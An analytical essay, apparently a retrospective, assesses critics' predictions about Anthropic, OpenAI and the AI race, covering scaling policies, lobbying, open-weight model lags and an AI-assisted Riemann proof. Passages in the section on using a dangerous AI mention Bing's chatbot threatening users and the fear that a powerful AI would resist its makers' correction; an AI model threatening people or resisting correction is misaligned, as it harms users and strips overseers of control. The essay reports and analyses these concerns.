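Public objections began with the release of Claude, Anthropic's first product, rather than with the company's founding. The earliest, an Effective Altruism Forum post called *Dear Anthropic people, please don't release Claude*, predicted that a release would accelerate an arms race between Google and Microsoft. Its author disliked the post and deleted most of it, so little of the argument is left to assess. One commenter suspected that Anthropic's staff were already considering this. Another wanted a fuller version because newcomers to AI safety tended to trust Anthropic by default.

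After *Core Views* appeared, a reader in *Anthropic*, the forum's discussion of it, asked why the company was deploying Claude, since this seemed only to increase the pressure to race. The reader added that if the purpose was to pay for research, the company should say so. Someone else recalled that FTX, the company's largest backer, had gone bankrupt, that Claude had reached a limited public about two months later, and that Google had invested $300 million roughly a month after that. This sequence suggests, but doesn't prove, that a laboratory that needs large sums and loses a sympathetic donor has to please a less sympathetic investor.

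In March, *Call to demand answers from Anthropic*, by a former AI safety researcher writing as sergia, accused the company of joining the race. The researcher compared Anthropic's strategy to protecting people from a deadly disease by developing it as fast as possible, and thought an organization could use a community's support to grow and then forget about ethics, as Bankman-Fried had done. Many readers disliked the tone. One of them still found it hard to say whether Anthropic was good or bad for AI safety, and was annoyed that the community had not made this uncertainty clearer to outsiders. Another commenter expected that effective altruists' funding from technology billionaires would keep them from seriously criticizing AI companies.

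Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, the organization behind LessWrong, made the complaint about trust more precisely. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, notes last updated on 7 April 2023, quotes him as worrying that the company's plan amounted to "we are the good guys". Under this plan, it would do a lot of capabilities research, gain influence, and then behave better than the others. Habryka argued that without trust in its leaders, Anthropic merely added another player to an arms race. Anthropic's supporters had recently misjudged Bankman-Fried's character, which was a good reason to doubt that they could judge Amodei's.

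In the same month, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had told investors that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch. Anthropic was using a reason to race to raise money. Connor Williams commented that people had already watched OpenAI take this route, and that he now had more hope in political limits on AI than in alignment research alone.

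Anthropic had finished an early Claude by the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, though releasing it might have brought a great deal of money and attention. In a LessWrong discussion, one commenter gave Anthropic credit for this restraint. Another replied that OpenAI employees had heard how good Claude was, and guessed, with about 30 percent confidence, that ChatGPT existed in substantial part because somebody had seen or heard about a Claude demonstration. If the guess is right, Anthropic contributed to the ChatGPT boom without releasing anything, but no document supports it, and the commenter had several other explanations in mind.

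The defender replied that OpenAI, not Anthropic, had decided to release ChatGPT, and ranked the options from least to most likely to speed up AI: building nothing, building something in complete secrecy, building something that competitors find out about, showing it off, and selling it. Anthropic had built a model that competitors knew about, but didn't go further until 2023, when it began selling it. Anthropic says it did so after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* said an employee had told them that the company wanted to stay near the front, so that its research was relevant, but not at the very front, where it would make the race worse.

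### How much does a small push matter?

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, published *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* in 2023. The essay disputes two arguments people use to defend companies like Anthropic, though it does not name the company.

The first argument was that advancing AI does little harm if others would soon have done the same work. Paul Christiano had argued this about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which he had helped to invent. The method trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and it made chatbots much more useful. Conjecture replied that few people work at the frontier and that they often overlook things that seem obvious later. It added that if every safety researcher reasoned this way, their small contributions to AI progress would add up.

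The second argument is that it is better to draw out existing models' hidden abilities promptly, so that society does not meet them all at once. Conjecture thought this was just another way to speed up progress. Players of the text game AI Dungeon knew for years that models reason better when they write out their steps. Once the trick became widely known, laboratories began to train models to do it.

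Conjecture illustrated its case with an exponential curve on which a slight early rise in capability brings the first lethal AI much closer. A commenter who had worked on alignment at DeepMind showed that a slight rise would not do this. If capability *C* grows at a rate proportional to itself, *dC*/*dt* = *kC*, and a discovery multiplies it by 1 + *b*, then every later level of capability arrives earlier by ln(1 + *b*)/*k*, however long ago the discovery was made. If capability doubles every year, an extra 10 percent brings the danger forward by about 50 days. The "small" rise in Conjecture's picture brought it forward by between a third and a half of the time that remained.

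Conjecture answered that the curve was only meant to remind people of compounding. For example, if a discovery attracts $2 billion of investment that grows by 20 percent a year, the total after ten years is over $12 billion. The commenter asked why anyone would measure progress in dollars.

For a single technique such as Christiano's, the commenter has the stronger argument. For a new company, though, money is the right thing to look at, because a strong competitor can persuade its rivals and their investors to spend more every year, which raises *k*. If *k* rises by 10 percent and stays there, the remaining time shrinks by an eleventh, so a danger eleven years away is now ten years away. Whether Anthropic brought the danger closer by weeks or by years therefore depends much less on its inventions than on how Google, Microsoft and OpenAI reacted to it, and neither side had any figures for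 that.

Conjecture's other argument does not depend on the curve. Investors and employers reward people for advancing AI, and a single group can do it without anybody else's consent. There will therefore be many arguments for doing so, and the most optimistic group will act on them even if everyone else thinks they are wrong. Conjecture wanted the case for advancing AI to be overwhelming rather than just plausible. The commenter reported feeling little of this temptation in alignment work, where colleagues disapproved of speeding AI up. That may be true of a university group, but Anthropic had investors, who reward such advances.

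### What Anthropic did next

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, which it presented as better than GPT-4 on a range of tests. This surprised several people who believed the company had promised not to advance the frontier. Moskovitz had understood this to be its policy. Someone who had discussed it with Amodei in October 2022 recalled that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only the second best. Some employees replied that this had been a priority at the time but never a commitment, and one did not recall having that impression before joining. Anthropic had published no such promise, so critics cannot show that it broke one, but they can fairly complain that it gained support from an impression it did little to correct.

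Defenders of Claude 3's release argued that scoring slightly better than GPT-4, which was already a year old, was unlikely to frighten anyone. A critic in *Anthropic announces new S.O.T.A. Claude 3* doubted that it matters whether a company's leaders care about safety if they must make the same decisions as everyone else to stay in the lead. *Was Releasing Claude 3 Net Negative* argued that OpenAI might invest less in alignment because Anthropic had reduced its lead, but that having Anthropic at the frontier had also improved OpenAI's alignment research and public commitments.

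There is some evidence of a race to the top. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the development of more capable models to specified safety measures, and OpenAI and DeepMind soon produced their own policies. Critics thought Anthropic had set a bad example, because the approach let companies write their own minimal rules and gave governments an excuse to wait. Christiano, who broadly favoured such policies, wrote that they were no substitute for regulation. Anthropic has since revised its policy, and some critics think the third version violates the spirit of the first.

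Anthropic's influence on law is similarly hard to classify, because the company has asked for regulation, as its founding argument implied it would, and has also tried to make that regulation lighter. Fortune (2024) counted Anthropic as a supporter of California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. Anthropic had first lobbied to remove the state's power to enforce safety rules before any harm occurred. Amodei later wrote an article against a proposed ban on state AI regulation, but he wanted any rules to focus narrowly on transparency and not be too burdensome. When both chambers of New York's legislature passed the RAISE safety bill, Anthropic complained that some of its key definitions were too broad or unclear.

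Anthropic was going to do less product development, but it now has a popular product. In 2025 a defender of the company on LessWrong estimated that Claude had 20 to 50 million monthly users. That same year, a critic on the site complained that Anthropic had moved from internal research and cautious demonstrations to commercial models for Amazon and the military. The critic also objected that the board had gained technology executives such as Reed Hastings, who built up Netflix, and had no independent oversight of safety.

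Karnofsky, by then an Anthropic employee, defended the company's position when Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025. He rejected the idea that every company would like to slow down and feels forced to race. If he is right, Anthropic's rivals would have hurried anyway, and its presence does less harm than critics suppose. He thought the company was successfully walking a "thin line" while racing to win. Amodei has defended not stopping more bluntly, saying that other countries would carry on and that anyone who proposes even a slight slowdown faces opposition backed by trillions of dollars of capital. Anthropic has itself raised a good deal of such capital, so his description also fits the pressure that critics expected the company to come under.

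The pattern Alexander noticed has continued. When Sutskever left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, a commenter on *Ilya Sutskever is starting Safe Superintelligence Inc* described a cycle in which an unhappy engineer leaves an AI company, starts a supposedly safer one, and becomes another competitor.

### Warnings that nobody can score yet

After Anthropic criticized New York's bill, one critic on LessWrong wrote that anybody working on AI capabilities at the company should stop. A similar comment makes an exception for alignment research, but warns that Anthropic's part in the race makes everyone "fall dead sooner and with a higher probability". Because these warnings are public, people could quote them after a disaster, so it is worth settling beforehand what they would prove.

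Humanity's survival will be very weak evidence about the risk of extinction. Suppose a pessimist puts that risk at 10 percent within a decade and an optimist puts it at 1 percent. The pessimist then gives survival a probability of 90 percent, and the optimist gives it 99 percent. If humanity is still here in ten years, the likelihood ratio in the optimist's favor will be only 1.1, which should hardly change anyone's mind.

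A charge of recklessness is easier to check because it concerns conduct. The critic of Anthropic's board made this charge in 2025, conceding that the company had released its models less recklessly than OpenAI but not accepting that as a defence. The charge would look weaker if Anthropic found a model unsafe in its own tests and held it back for months while a rival took its customers. It would look stronger if the company loosened a safety threshold just as a model reached it, or shortened its testing to match a competitor's release. A delay that did the company no commercial harm would show little either way.

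Whether employees should leave depends on what happens when they do. If many careful employees leave, the companies then weaken their safety teams, and governments do nothing, Alexander will have been right that pressure falls on those most capable of shame. If the departures make it harder for the companies to hire, or help bring about binding limits on all of them, the critics will have been right. Judging this would require looking at both the companies that lost staff and the rivals that did not.

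Before joining Anthropic in 2021, at least one employee began a list of events that would make him quit. He has made a few of them public, including a severe or wilful violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy. A critic then asked him what could ever count as a violation if the third version of the policy did not.

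## How much of what these critics predicted has happened?

Most of the warnings about Anthropic are too recent to check, but about a decade has passed since the objections made to OpenAI between 2015 and 2017. Many of the predictions were conditional, so the table lists each one with any condition its author attached. "Untested" means that the condition has not been met, so the prediction has been neither confirmed nor refuted.

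| Critic and claim | Condition | What had happened by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander: AI passes very quickly from below human level to far above it | None | The climb took years, though it became very fast in 2026 | Wrong so far |
| Alexander: publishing lets the least careful developer launch a superintelligence | Hard takeoff and difficult control | No hard takeoff, but anyone can download models a few months behind the best | Untested |
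| Alexander: people cannot use a powerful AI as they use a tool | The AI is powerful enough to be frightening | People use, sell and switch off AIs that can break into well-protected systems | Wrong so far |
| Alexander: many roughly equal AIs coexist | Slow progress and easy control | Several companies are within months of one another, though control is imperfect | Mostly right |
| Alexander: competitors or the government cut a dominant company down to size | One company dominates without a hard takeoff | No company dominates | Untested |
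| Alexander and Hoffman: competing developers give up caution | Competition is intense | Hurried releases, but also stronger safeguards for the most capable models | Partly right |
| Bostrom: more developers reach the front, and the leader cannot pause | Code and science stay open into the final stage | Leads are short, although the leaders keep their best work closed | Right result, condition half met |
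| Bostrom: computing power and data decide who leads | All developers have the same algorithms | Developers no longer share everything, and the richest are not always ahead | Unclear |
| Bostrom: early openness does not guarantee later sharing | A lab can stop whenever it chooses | OpenAI has kept its leading models closed since 2020 | Right |
| Hoffman: DeepMind loses its comfortable lead | The labs' work is relevant to superintelligence | OpenAI caught up, and an Anthropic model now leads | Right |
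| Hoffman: OpenAI's publications create more close competitors | The same | Many competitors, most of them after OpenAI had closed its best models | Right result, doubtful mechanism |
| Hoffman: the labs' work is largely irrelevant to superintelligence | None; he thought this the likelier case | The labs' models prove famous theorems and do skilled work | Wrong |
| Hoffman: alignment groups find it harder to get money and talent | The labs' work is largely irrelevant | The condition failed, and the evidence on funding is thin | Unproven |

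Adding up the verdicts would not produce a fair ranking, because the totals depend on how the claims are divided. Several verdicts could also reasonably have gone the other way.

### From GPT-2 to the Riemann hypothesis

In the copy of *Should AI Be Open?* on Alexander's own blog, the example of a hard takeoff is an AI that goes from the level of a cow to solving the Riemann hypothesis in a month. The hypothesis, a conjecture about how often prime numbers occur, has been unsolved since 1859.

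On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written programs had checked it.

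The start of the month is harder to date because nobody has defined a cow-level AI. GPT-2, which could write a page of fairly coherent prose, is one candidate. OpenAI announced it seven years and nine months before the proof. The interval is almost exactly four years if counted from ChatGPT and nearly eleven if counted from Alexander's essay.

The interval is even shorter only if it starts with an AI that already surpassed any cow. Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that a language model first settled a somewhat famous open problem, the Erdős unit distance conjecture, exactly six months before Alpöge's announcement. The progress in those six months was still startling. The Riemann hypothesis was one of the Millennium problems, a short list of the most prestigious problems in mathematics. After OpenAI solved another of them in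 September, experienced forecasters gave only a 10 percent chance that any more would be solved by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

The AI in Alexander's example also worked alone. Alpöge, by contrast, spent months guiding Claude, according to a digest of the press coverage (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

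A broader measure also points to rapid but steady growth. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, an organization that tests AI systems, on the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long a person would need. For the best closed models, this length doubles about every five and a half months, or grows roughly 13 percent a month. At that rate, AI becomes very capable within a few years, but developers can test many intermediate models along the way. Alexander assumed, in arguing against openness, that they would have almost no time to do so.

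A hard takeoff could still begin from here. Yudkowsky called the proof the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams thinks the ability behind it might also help speed up AI research, but might not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. The December 2015 forecast was wrong about how AI reached its present level, but may still be right about what happens next.

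Alexander did better at predicting how the progress would come about. He had guessed that it might largely consist of adding zeros to the number of simulated neurons. Larger models trained with more computing power have driven much of the progress, which Sutskever did not expect in early 2016. But Alexander missed that each zero costs money and takes time. In his 2023 Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, he made an argument that explains the delay: a company that has just spent $100 million on computers will need a while to raise $1 billion for bigger ones.

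Alexander offered this as a guess at how OpenAI might justify its speed. If laboratories do more research early, they use up the easy improvements, and further progress has to wait for more computers. If they hold back, a later AI might discover those improvements itself and leap ahead before anyone noticed. Alexander doubted that the trade was worth making. But if the argument is correct, his forecast of a hard takeoff failed partly because people ignored his advice and hurried, which helped prevent one.

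### Can anybody use a dangerous AI?

Alexander mocked Musk and Altman for discussing who would "use" a superintelligence, as if it were a microwave. He granted that people could use a chess computer, but asked whether they could also use AIs "powerful enough to be scary".

By that standard, there is some evidence. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under the company's safety rules. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra as a product that week, with added safeguards.

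Alexander also feared that a powerful AI would resist its makers' attempts to correct it. In June 2026, after a US export control order, Anthropic disabled its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for every user, according to *OpenAI launching most advanced GPT model after delaying release* (2026). So a company can still switch off an AI far more capable than anything available in 2015.

Controlling AI is not easy, though. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened its users, and Astral Codex Ten reported that AI companies freely admitted they could not really control their systems. Alexander's main claim was about AI far above human ability, which nobody has built. He had argued that tests on a cow-level AI would reveal little about a superhuman one, and the same reasoning applies to Astra. People have been able to use each generation of AI so far, but this is weak evidence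 that they could use a superintelligence.

### Others gave away what OpenAI kept

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because customers reached it through Anthropic, but nobody can switch off a model whose weights, the numbers that training produces, are free to download. Altman had promised to make everything OpenAI developed available to everyone, but OpenAI has released the weights of only older, smaller or specialized models. Other companies came much closer to doing what Alexander feared.

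*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag between open and closed models. For each major open model, Raschka counted back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well on a common index.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 130 |
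| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

These figures understate the closed companies' lead if those companies have stronger models they haven't released. The gap also depends on the skill being measured. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, finds that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, is six to seven months behind in hacking ability.

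So a careless person can now get an AI that was the best in the world a few months earlier. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of open-weight models, found that developers differ widely in their safety practices and have no common standard for deciding when to release a model. Alexander was right that strong AI would soon reach people who had done nothing to make it safe.

But Alexander expected the most careless person in the world to set the pace of AI research. The leading companies set it, not someone who is three or six months behind, and on 1 September 2026 the top four models on an index that Mozilla cites were all closed. A person who downloads a model also gets less than Dr. Amoral did. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases, and none included the full account of the training data that the standard definition of open source requires. The person can run and adapt the model,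 but would have to work out how to build a better one.

These predictions may soon face a harder test. If the gap in hacking ability stays at six to seven months, a model with Astra's skills will be free to download around March or April 2027, without OpenAI's safeguards. A wave of serious attacks would then support Alexander's claim that one careless owner can do great harm, even though his hard takeoff scenario has not happened. If defenders use the same models to repair their systems first, Altman's belief that many AIs would restrain the few bad actors will look more plausible than it did in 2015.

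### Did openness or commerce tighten the competition?

Bostrom had warned that a developer with a short lead would lose it by stopping for six months of safety work. The leading developers of 2026 are in that position. On 3 December, the best publicly available model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had reached a level that Anthropic had passed 93 days earlier, according to Raschka. If Anthropic paused for six months and other developers kept improving at the same rate, anyone could download an equally good model about halfway through the pause.

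Bostrom warned that this would happen if developers shared their code and science until the end. But the leading companies stopped sharing their best work years ago, and their closest competitors are other closed companies. Astral Codex Ten wrote in 2023 that Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable models a few months after OpenAI's GPT models appeared. It also noted that little-known start-ups had produced Stable Diffusion and Midjourney a few months after DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. Without sharing GPT-3, OpenAI had shown its rivals that such a system was possible and that people would pay for it.

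By 2026 customers were paying a great deal for AI. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at more than $65 billion a year, most of it from the kind of coding and office work that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can now often do too. Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, processes over 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, twice what OpenAI's paid interface handled at the end of March. This much money gives a company reason to catch up whether or not anybody publishes the designs.

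Openness did contribute to AI progress, though much of it came from organizations other than OpenAI. Modern language models use the Transformer, a neural network design that engineers at Google Brain shared openly in 2017, according to Chatham House, a British policy institute. Google would have published it even if OpenAI had never existed. Bostrom thought a little more openness would have only a modest effect on the speed of AI progress. The Transformer's enormous effect does not refute him, because publishing such work was already normal at Google.

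Bostrom also pointed out that a company can benefit commercially from openness by giving software away to increase demand for something else it sells, such as technical support. Amazon rents out computers, so it could profit from a free model that customers run on them. Alexander was arguing against people who wanted to give AI away on principle, and he did not consider that companies might do so for profit.

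Critics can thus be right about a result but wrong about its cause, in which case following their advice might not have prevented it. Alexander advised OpenAI to stop publishing. OpenAI largely did so by 2020, for its own reasons, and the competition became closer. If publishing had been the main cause of the close competition, OpenAI's strongest rivals should have fallen behind once it stopped.

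Hoffman's warning holds up better on this test. He thought OpenAI was dangerous simply because it was a second strong laboratory, so closing its models would not have removed the danger. But he also blamed its publications for creating rivals, and most of today's rivals came later and learned from many sources. He expected the danger to come from two teams that distrusted each other, and did not describe a market in which dozens of companies compete for customers.

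Bostrom's claim about computing power is harder to assess. He expected it to decide the race if everyone had the same algorithms, and the leaders in 2026 are rich, which fits his claim. But among developers of open models, Amazon, one of the world's largest owners of computers, is about three months behind Moonshot, a Chinese start-up. Either Moonshot has better methods, and Bostrom's condition of equal algorithms does not hold, or computing power matters less than he thought.

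### Alexander's second history of the race

In December 2015 Alexander wrote that a race had already begun and described OpenAI as a desperate attempt by careful people to keep up. By 2022 he thought OpenAI had probably started a race, and in the 2023 essay on Astral Codex Ten he no longer had any doubt. He wrote that the main aim of people in alignment in the early 2010s had been to avoid a race. DeepMind was the first big AI company, so they planned to leave it alone, let it go slowly and avoid hype. In his account, Musk "murdered that plan" when he founded OpenAI.

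The two accounts have something in common, since even in 2015 Alexander mentioned a hope that all the best researchers would join one careful team, and a race that has already begun can still get worse. But they differ on OpenAI's role. In the first, careful developers founded OpenAI because they could no longer go slowly, while in the second they could have gone slowly until OpenAI made that impossible.

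Hindsight bias may explain the change, but Alexander also had new evidence. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, had helped Microsoft launch the Bing chatbot in February, and was planning to announce GPT-4 within months. He thought society had not even partly adapted to any of them. He compared the company to an oil firm that promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. He also argued that OpenAI's research had cut the time alignment researchers had left. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their estimated date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, which he thought was something of an overreaction. This evidence is about OpenAI's behavior after its founding and does not show whether a race was already under way in 2015.

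Only the first account is an objection made at the time. Combining the 2015 essay's date with the 2023 essay's accusation would credit Alexander with a prediction he never made.

Blaming OpenAI for the race also requires guessing what would have happened without it. Google would still have had the Transformer, and Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu had AI groups older than OpenAI. Rivals may have matched OpenAI's language models quickly because they were about to build them anyway, or because OpenAI had shown them what to build. (Anthropic, one of those rivals, came out of OpenAI.) The order of events fits both explanations. If the race would have begun a year or two later without OpenAI, its founders are responsible only for starting it that much sooner, but if Google would have kept its chatbots in the laboratory for a decade, they are responsible for most of the race.

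### Hoffman was right about the case he thought less likely

Hoffman predicted that DeepMind would lose the lead that allowed it to stop and check its work, and it did. Astral Codex Ten judged that OpenAI had caught up by 2023, and in December 2026 Raschka found Anthropic ahead. The size of the lead DeepMind lost is less certain, since Hoffman soon conceded that he might have overestimated it.

He also expected rivals to skip safety steps, and the evidence for this is mixed. According to Axios, executives and researchers at the AI companies increasingly believe that they cannot safely slow down on their own. The release of the Bing chatbot also looks rushed. Alexander suggested, in what he called "total guesswork", that Microsoft had received a rough draft of GPT-4 and released it without important steps that OpenAI would have taken. If so, the motive was probably commercial, whereas each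 team in Hoffman's story rushes because it fears that the other will release something dangerous.

To address this problem, OpenAI's Charter promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. Alexander welcomed the promise in 2023 but asked who would decide when a project was close enough. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, marked the beginning of the "AGI era" (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model*, 2026). It then released several more products that autumn and kept competing with Anthropic.

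On the other hand, OpenAI's own rules required stronger safeguards for Astra because of its hacking ability, and the company added them for the release. This suggests that OpenAI had not given up caution altogether. But it released Astra within days of announcing that the model had reached the Critical level, so the episode does not show that the company would accept a long delay for safety.

OpenAI did postpone an earlier model, GPT-5.6, in June, but at the request of the US government, which feared that other countries' military or intelligence services might misuse such models. This weakens the claim that nobody in a race can pause, but it is weak evidence that a company would pause unprompted, because a government can ask all the leading American companies to wait, while a company that waits alone may fall behind its competitors.

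Hoffman's worst prediction was the case he thought more likely, in which the work of OpenAI and DeepMind had little to do with superintelligence. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of his post similarly wrote that machine-learning research was not general at all, and that even its more flexible methods worked only when researchers fitted a model to one particular task. By 2026 a single model could write software, hold a conversation and help prove the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI has a commercial interest in announcing an AGI era, but the theorems are correct regardless. Present methods might still stall before superintelligence, but these results make it hard to call the labs' research largely irrelevant to it.

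Hoffman deserves only partial credit for predicting the race. He understood what a strong second laboratory might do if AI progressed, but he thought such progress was less likely than not. We should therefore trust his judgment about the effects of a second laboratory more than his forecasts of AI progress.

Hoffman also feared that OpenAI would leave groups such as MIRI and FHI short of money and recruits. The earliest evidence suggests otherwise, since Open Philanthropy gave MIRI seven and a half times as much in October 2017 as it had the year before. But one grant to one group is weak evidence, and the funder might have given still more if OpenAI had not existed. Testing the claim properly would take years of budgets and hiring records, as well as an estimate of what these groups would otherwise have received. It is also less clear what would count as a loss, since the labs' models turned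 out to matter. Hoffman would have regarded a researcher who joined OpenAI instead of MIRI in 2017 as diverted from the real problem, but that researcher may have spent the following years studying the systems that now need aligning.

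## What else was said at the time, and who was wrong?

Alexander, Bostrom and Hoffman are the critics people still quote, but many others commented on OpenAI in its first two years. The lab launched during NIPS, the main academic machine learning conference, where much of the field heard the news together. Nuit Blanche's *Around blogs in 78 minutes* (2015) gathered several reactions, including Sébastien Bubeck's *On the spirit of NIPS 2015 and OpenAI* (2015), which drew 18 comments, and a post by David J. Klein described as "some thoughts, mostly questions". Open Philanthropy cited Alexander's essay when it explained its grant, but neither of these posts.

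### Objections that had little to do with a race

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning who had chaired the conference, doubted that open algorithms were worth much by themselves. In *OpenAI won't benefit humanity without data-sharing* (The Guardian, 14 December 2015), he compared machine learning to baking. The programmer supplies the recipe, but making the cake also takes ingredients (data) and an oven (a large computing facility). Google and Facebook could safely publish their recipes because they kept their data about everyone to themselves. Lawrence wrote that the ideas behind the boom had all come from universities, and that a shortage of data and computing power had held progress back. He asked how OpenAI would get enough data to make progress.

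He was right about what limited progress, at a time when Sutskever still thought ideas mattered more than computing clusters. But he overestimated how hard the ingredients would be to get. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages, which companies other than Google could collect. He also did not expect companies to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and use without having any training data.

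His complaint about sharing has held up better. Early AI researchers often disclosed their training data, but according to FT Chinese the leading developers now tend to withhold the details, partly to protect themselves from copyright suits and partly to keep an advantage. Outsiders can run a free model but can seldom check what went into it. By 2024 his concern was accountability, and he argued in *State of Open* that technology companies need outside scrutiny and open development (Lawrence, 2024).

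OpenAI's founders heard the objection about data in a public question session, excerpted in Futurism's *The Best Answers From the OpenAI AMA*. A participant pointed out that proprietary data gave Google and Facebook an advantage, and asked whether OpenAI would distribute data more widely. Wojciech Zaremba, one of the founders, answered that OpenAI would build a dataset if it identified one that would advance research. Such a dataset would help researchers but do little to reduce the companies' advantage.

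OpenAI said it wanted a good outcome for all, but Patrick Lin, a philosopher at Cal Poly who studies the ethics of automation, asked in MIT Technology Review on 15 December who would get to define it. Some of the backers were known for libertarian views that the public might not share. He thought Tesla, Musk's car company, had behaved questionably by testing unfinished self-driving software on public roads. He also warned that things could go wrong even without a profit motive.

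The backers' politics mattered less than Lin feared, at least directly, since Musk left in 2018 and Microsoft became a major investor the next year. His last point was barely tested, because OpenAI brought the profit motive back in 2019. But his question about who decides what would benefit humanity is still difficult. Formally, that was up to the non-profit's board, but when the board dismissed Altman in 2023, it could not keep him out.

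Other people thought the whole subject was remote. MIT Technology Review's launch report noted that most talks at the conference were about new mathematical methods and were hardly alarming. It said that deep learning had made great progress with images and speech, but that even "toddler-like levels of intelligence" would probably require much more. The reporter gave no date, so the claim is hard to refute, and much more did turn out to be needed. Still, a reader would probably not have guessed from the report that systems built on deep learning would be proving famous theorems within eleven years.

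The sceptics' timescales were too long, but OpenAI's own research director, Sutskever, gave a similar one in an interview soon after the launch. Luke Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI until 2015, transcribed the interview. According to Muehlhauser, Sutskever thought human-level AI might arrive in "some number of decades", and that there was nothing to lose by starting to think about it.

Lawrence's question about data and computing is close to a more basic doubt, that a non-profit could never keep up with Google. This was largely right about the non-profit. According to *OpenAI Under Fire*, the lab soon found that its backers' $1 billion commitment would not be enough. But OpenAI did catch up as a company, so a sceptic who predicted in 2015 that OpenAI itself would not match Google was wrong. Even the doubt about non-profits does not always hold. Real World Data Science's *An AI for humanity*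 (2023) reports that the press once dismissed the publicly funded Human Genome Project on the grounds that it could not possibly compete with business. The project succeeded, and its economic impact came to nearly $1 trillion on an investment of about $4 billion.

### The welcome

In *OpenAI — quick thoughts*, Ben Goertzel, who would soon defend openness against Alexander, called the lab "a Very Good Thing" and congratulated its founders on realizing that open source was the best route to safety. In private, they were already planning to limit openness. Goertzel also expected OpenAI to look beyond deep learning if another approach did well, and perhaps to fund outside projects such as his own, OpenCog. Instead, it stuck with deep learning and sold access to its best models. His forecast failed about as clearly as any critic's, but people have little reason to quote praise that turned out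 to be wrong.

Most other reactions were friendly or merely curious. One attendee's *Workshop notes in NIPS conference 2015* (2015) remarked that the extremely high funding made people wonder what OpenAI would achieve in a few years. On 26 December, the Future of Life Institute's *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (2015) called the launch exciting. The institute had also republished *Should AI Be Open?*, and it carried an interview, *Inside OpenAI*, in which the lab reported that dozens of places had written to offer help, including computing power. A historian could therefore cite the institute's website as evidence either that the safety community saw the danger or that it welcomed the launch.

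Safety-minded researchers also had a chance to object in person months before OpenAI launched, when Altman held a dinner in Menlo Park to discuss starting an AI research organization. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Paul Christiano came, along with Musk, Brockman and Sutskever. Whatever Amodei, Olah and Christiano said there, all three later worked at OpenAI.

MIRI welcomed OpenAI's launch, although Yudkowsky later became a critic of OpenAI. On launch day MIRI's head, Nate Soares, wrote in *OpenAI and other news* (2015) that he was excited to see OpenAI join the field and optimistic that it would produce promising alignment research as well as more capable AI. He had been talking with Altman and Brockman as they put their team together, and looked forward to collaborating.

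In November 2021 Soares struck out the sentence about his excitement and explained that it was misleading. As far as he could recall, he had felt "some cautious optimism plus a bunch of pessimism" and had written only from the optimism. He had expected OpenAI mainly to advance capabilities, and had hoped it would also do a good amount of alignment research. The correction is candid, but he was recalling what he had felt almost six years earlier. Until he made it, a donor or job-seeker who looked up MIRI's opinion of OpenAI would have found an endorsement.

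Yudkowsky does not seem to have published an objection that month. In October 2021 he wrote on Twitter that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival", and that the harm outweighed everything else anyone involved had done in their lives. In a 2025 interview with Ezra Klein, quoted on Quotewise, he described his reaction in 2015. He said that OpenAI had come out of a conference on the risk of AI disaster and was "basically the worst possible way of doing anything", because the problem had never been that secret elites might get AI, but that nobody knew how to build it.

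Yudkowsky may well have held this view in 2015, since Alexander made nearly the same argument that December and Soares remembers being pessimistic too. But Yudkowsky's complaint differed somewhat between his two later statements. In 2021 he said Musk's new lab had destroyed a "nascent spirit of cooperation" among AI developers, while in 2025 he attacked openness and acceleration. Anyone who credits him with foresight has to choose one of these complaints, and there is no dated record from the time of him making either. If he did hold either view in 2015, the public could not have learned it from MIRI's cheerful announcement.

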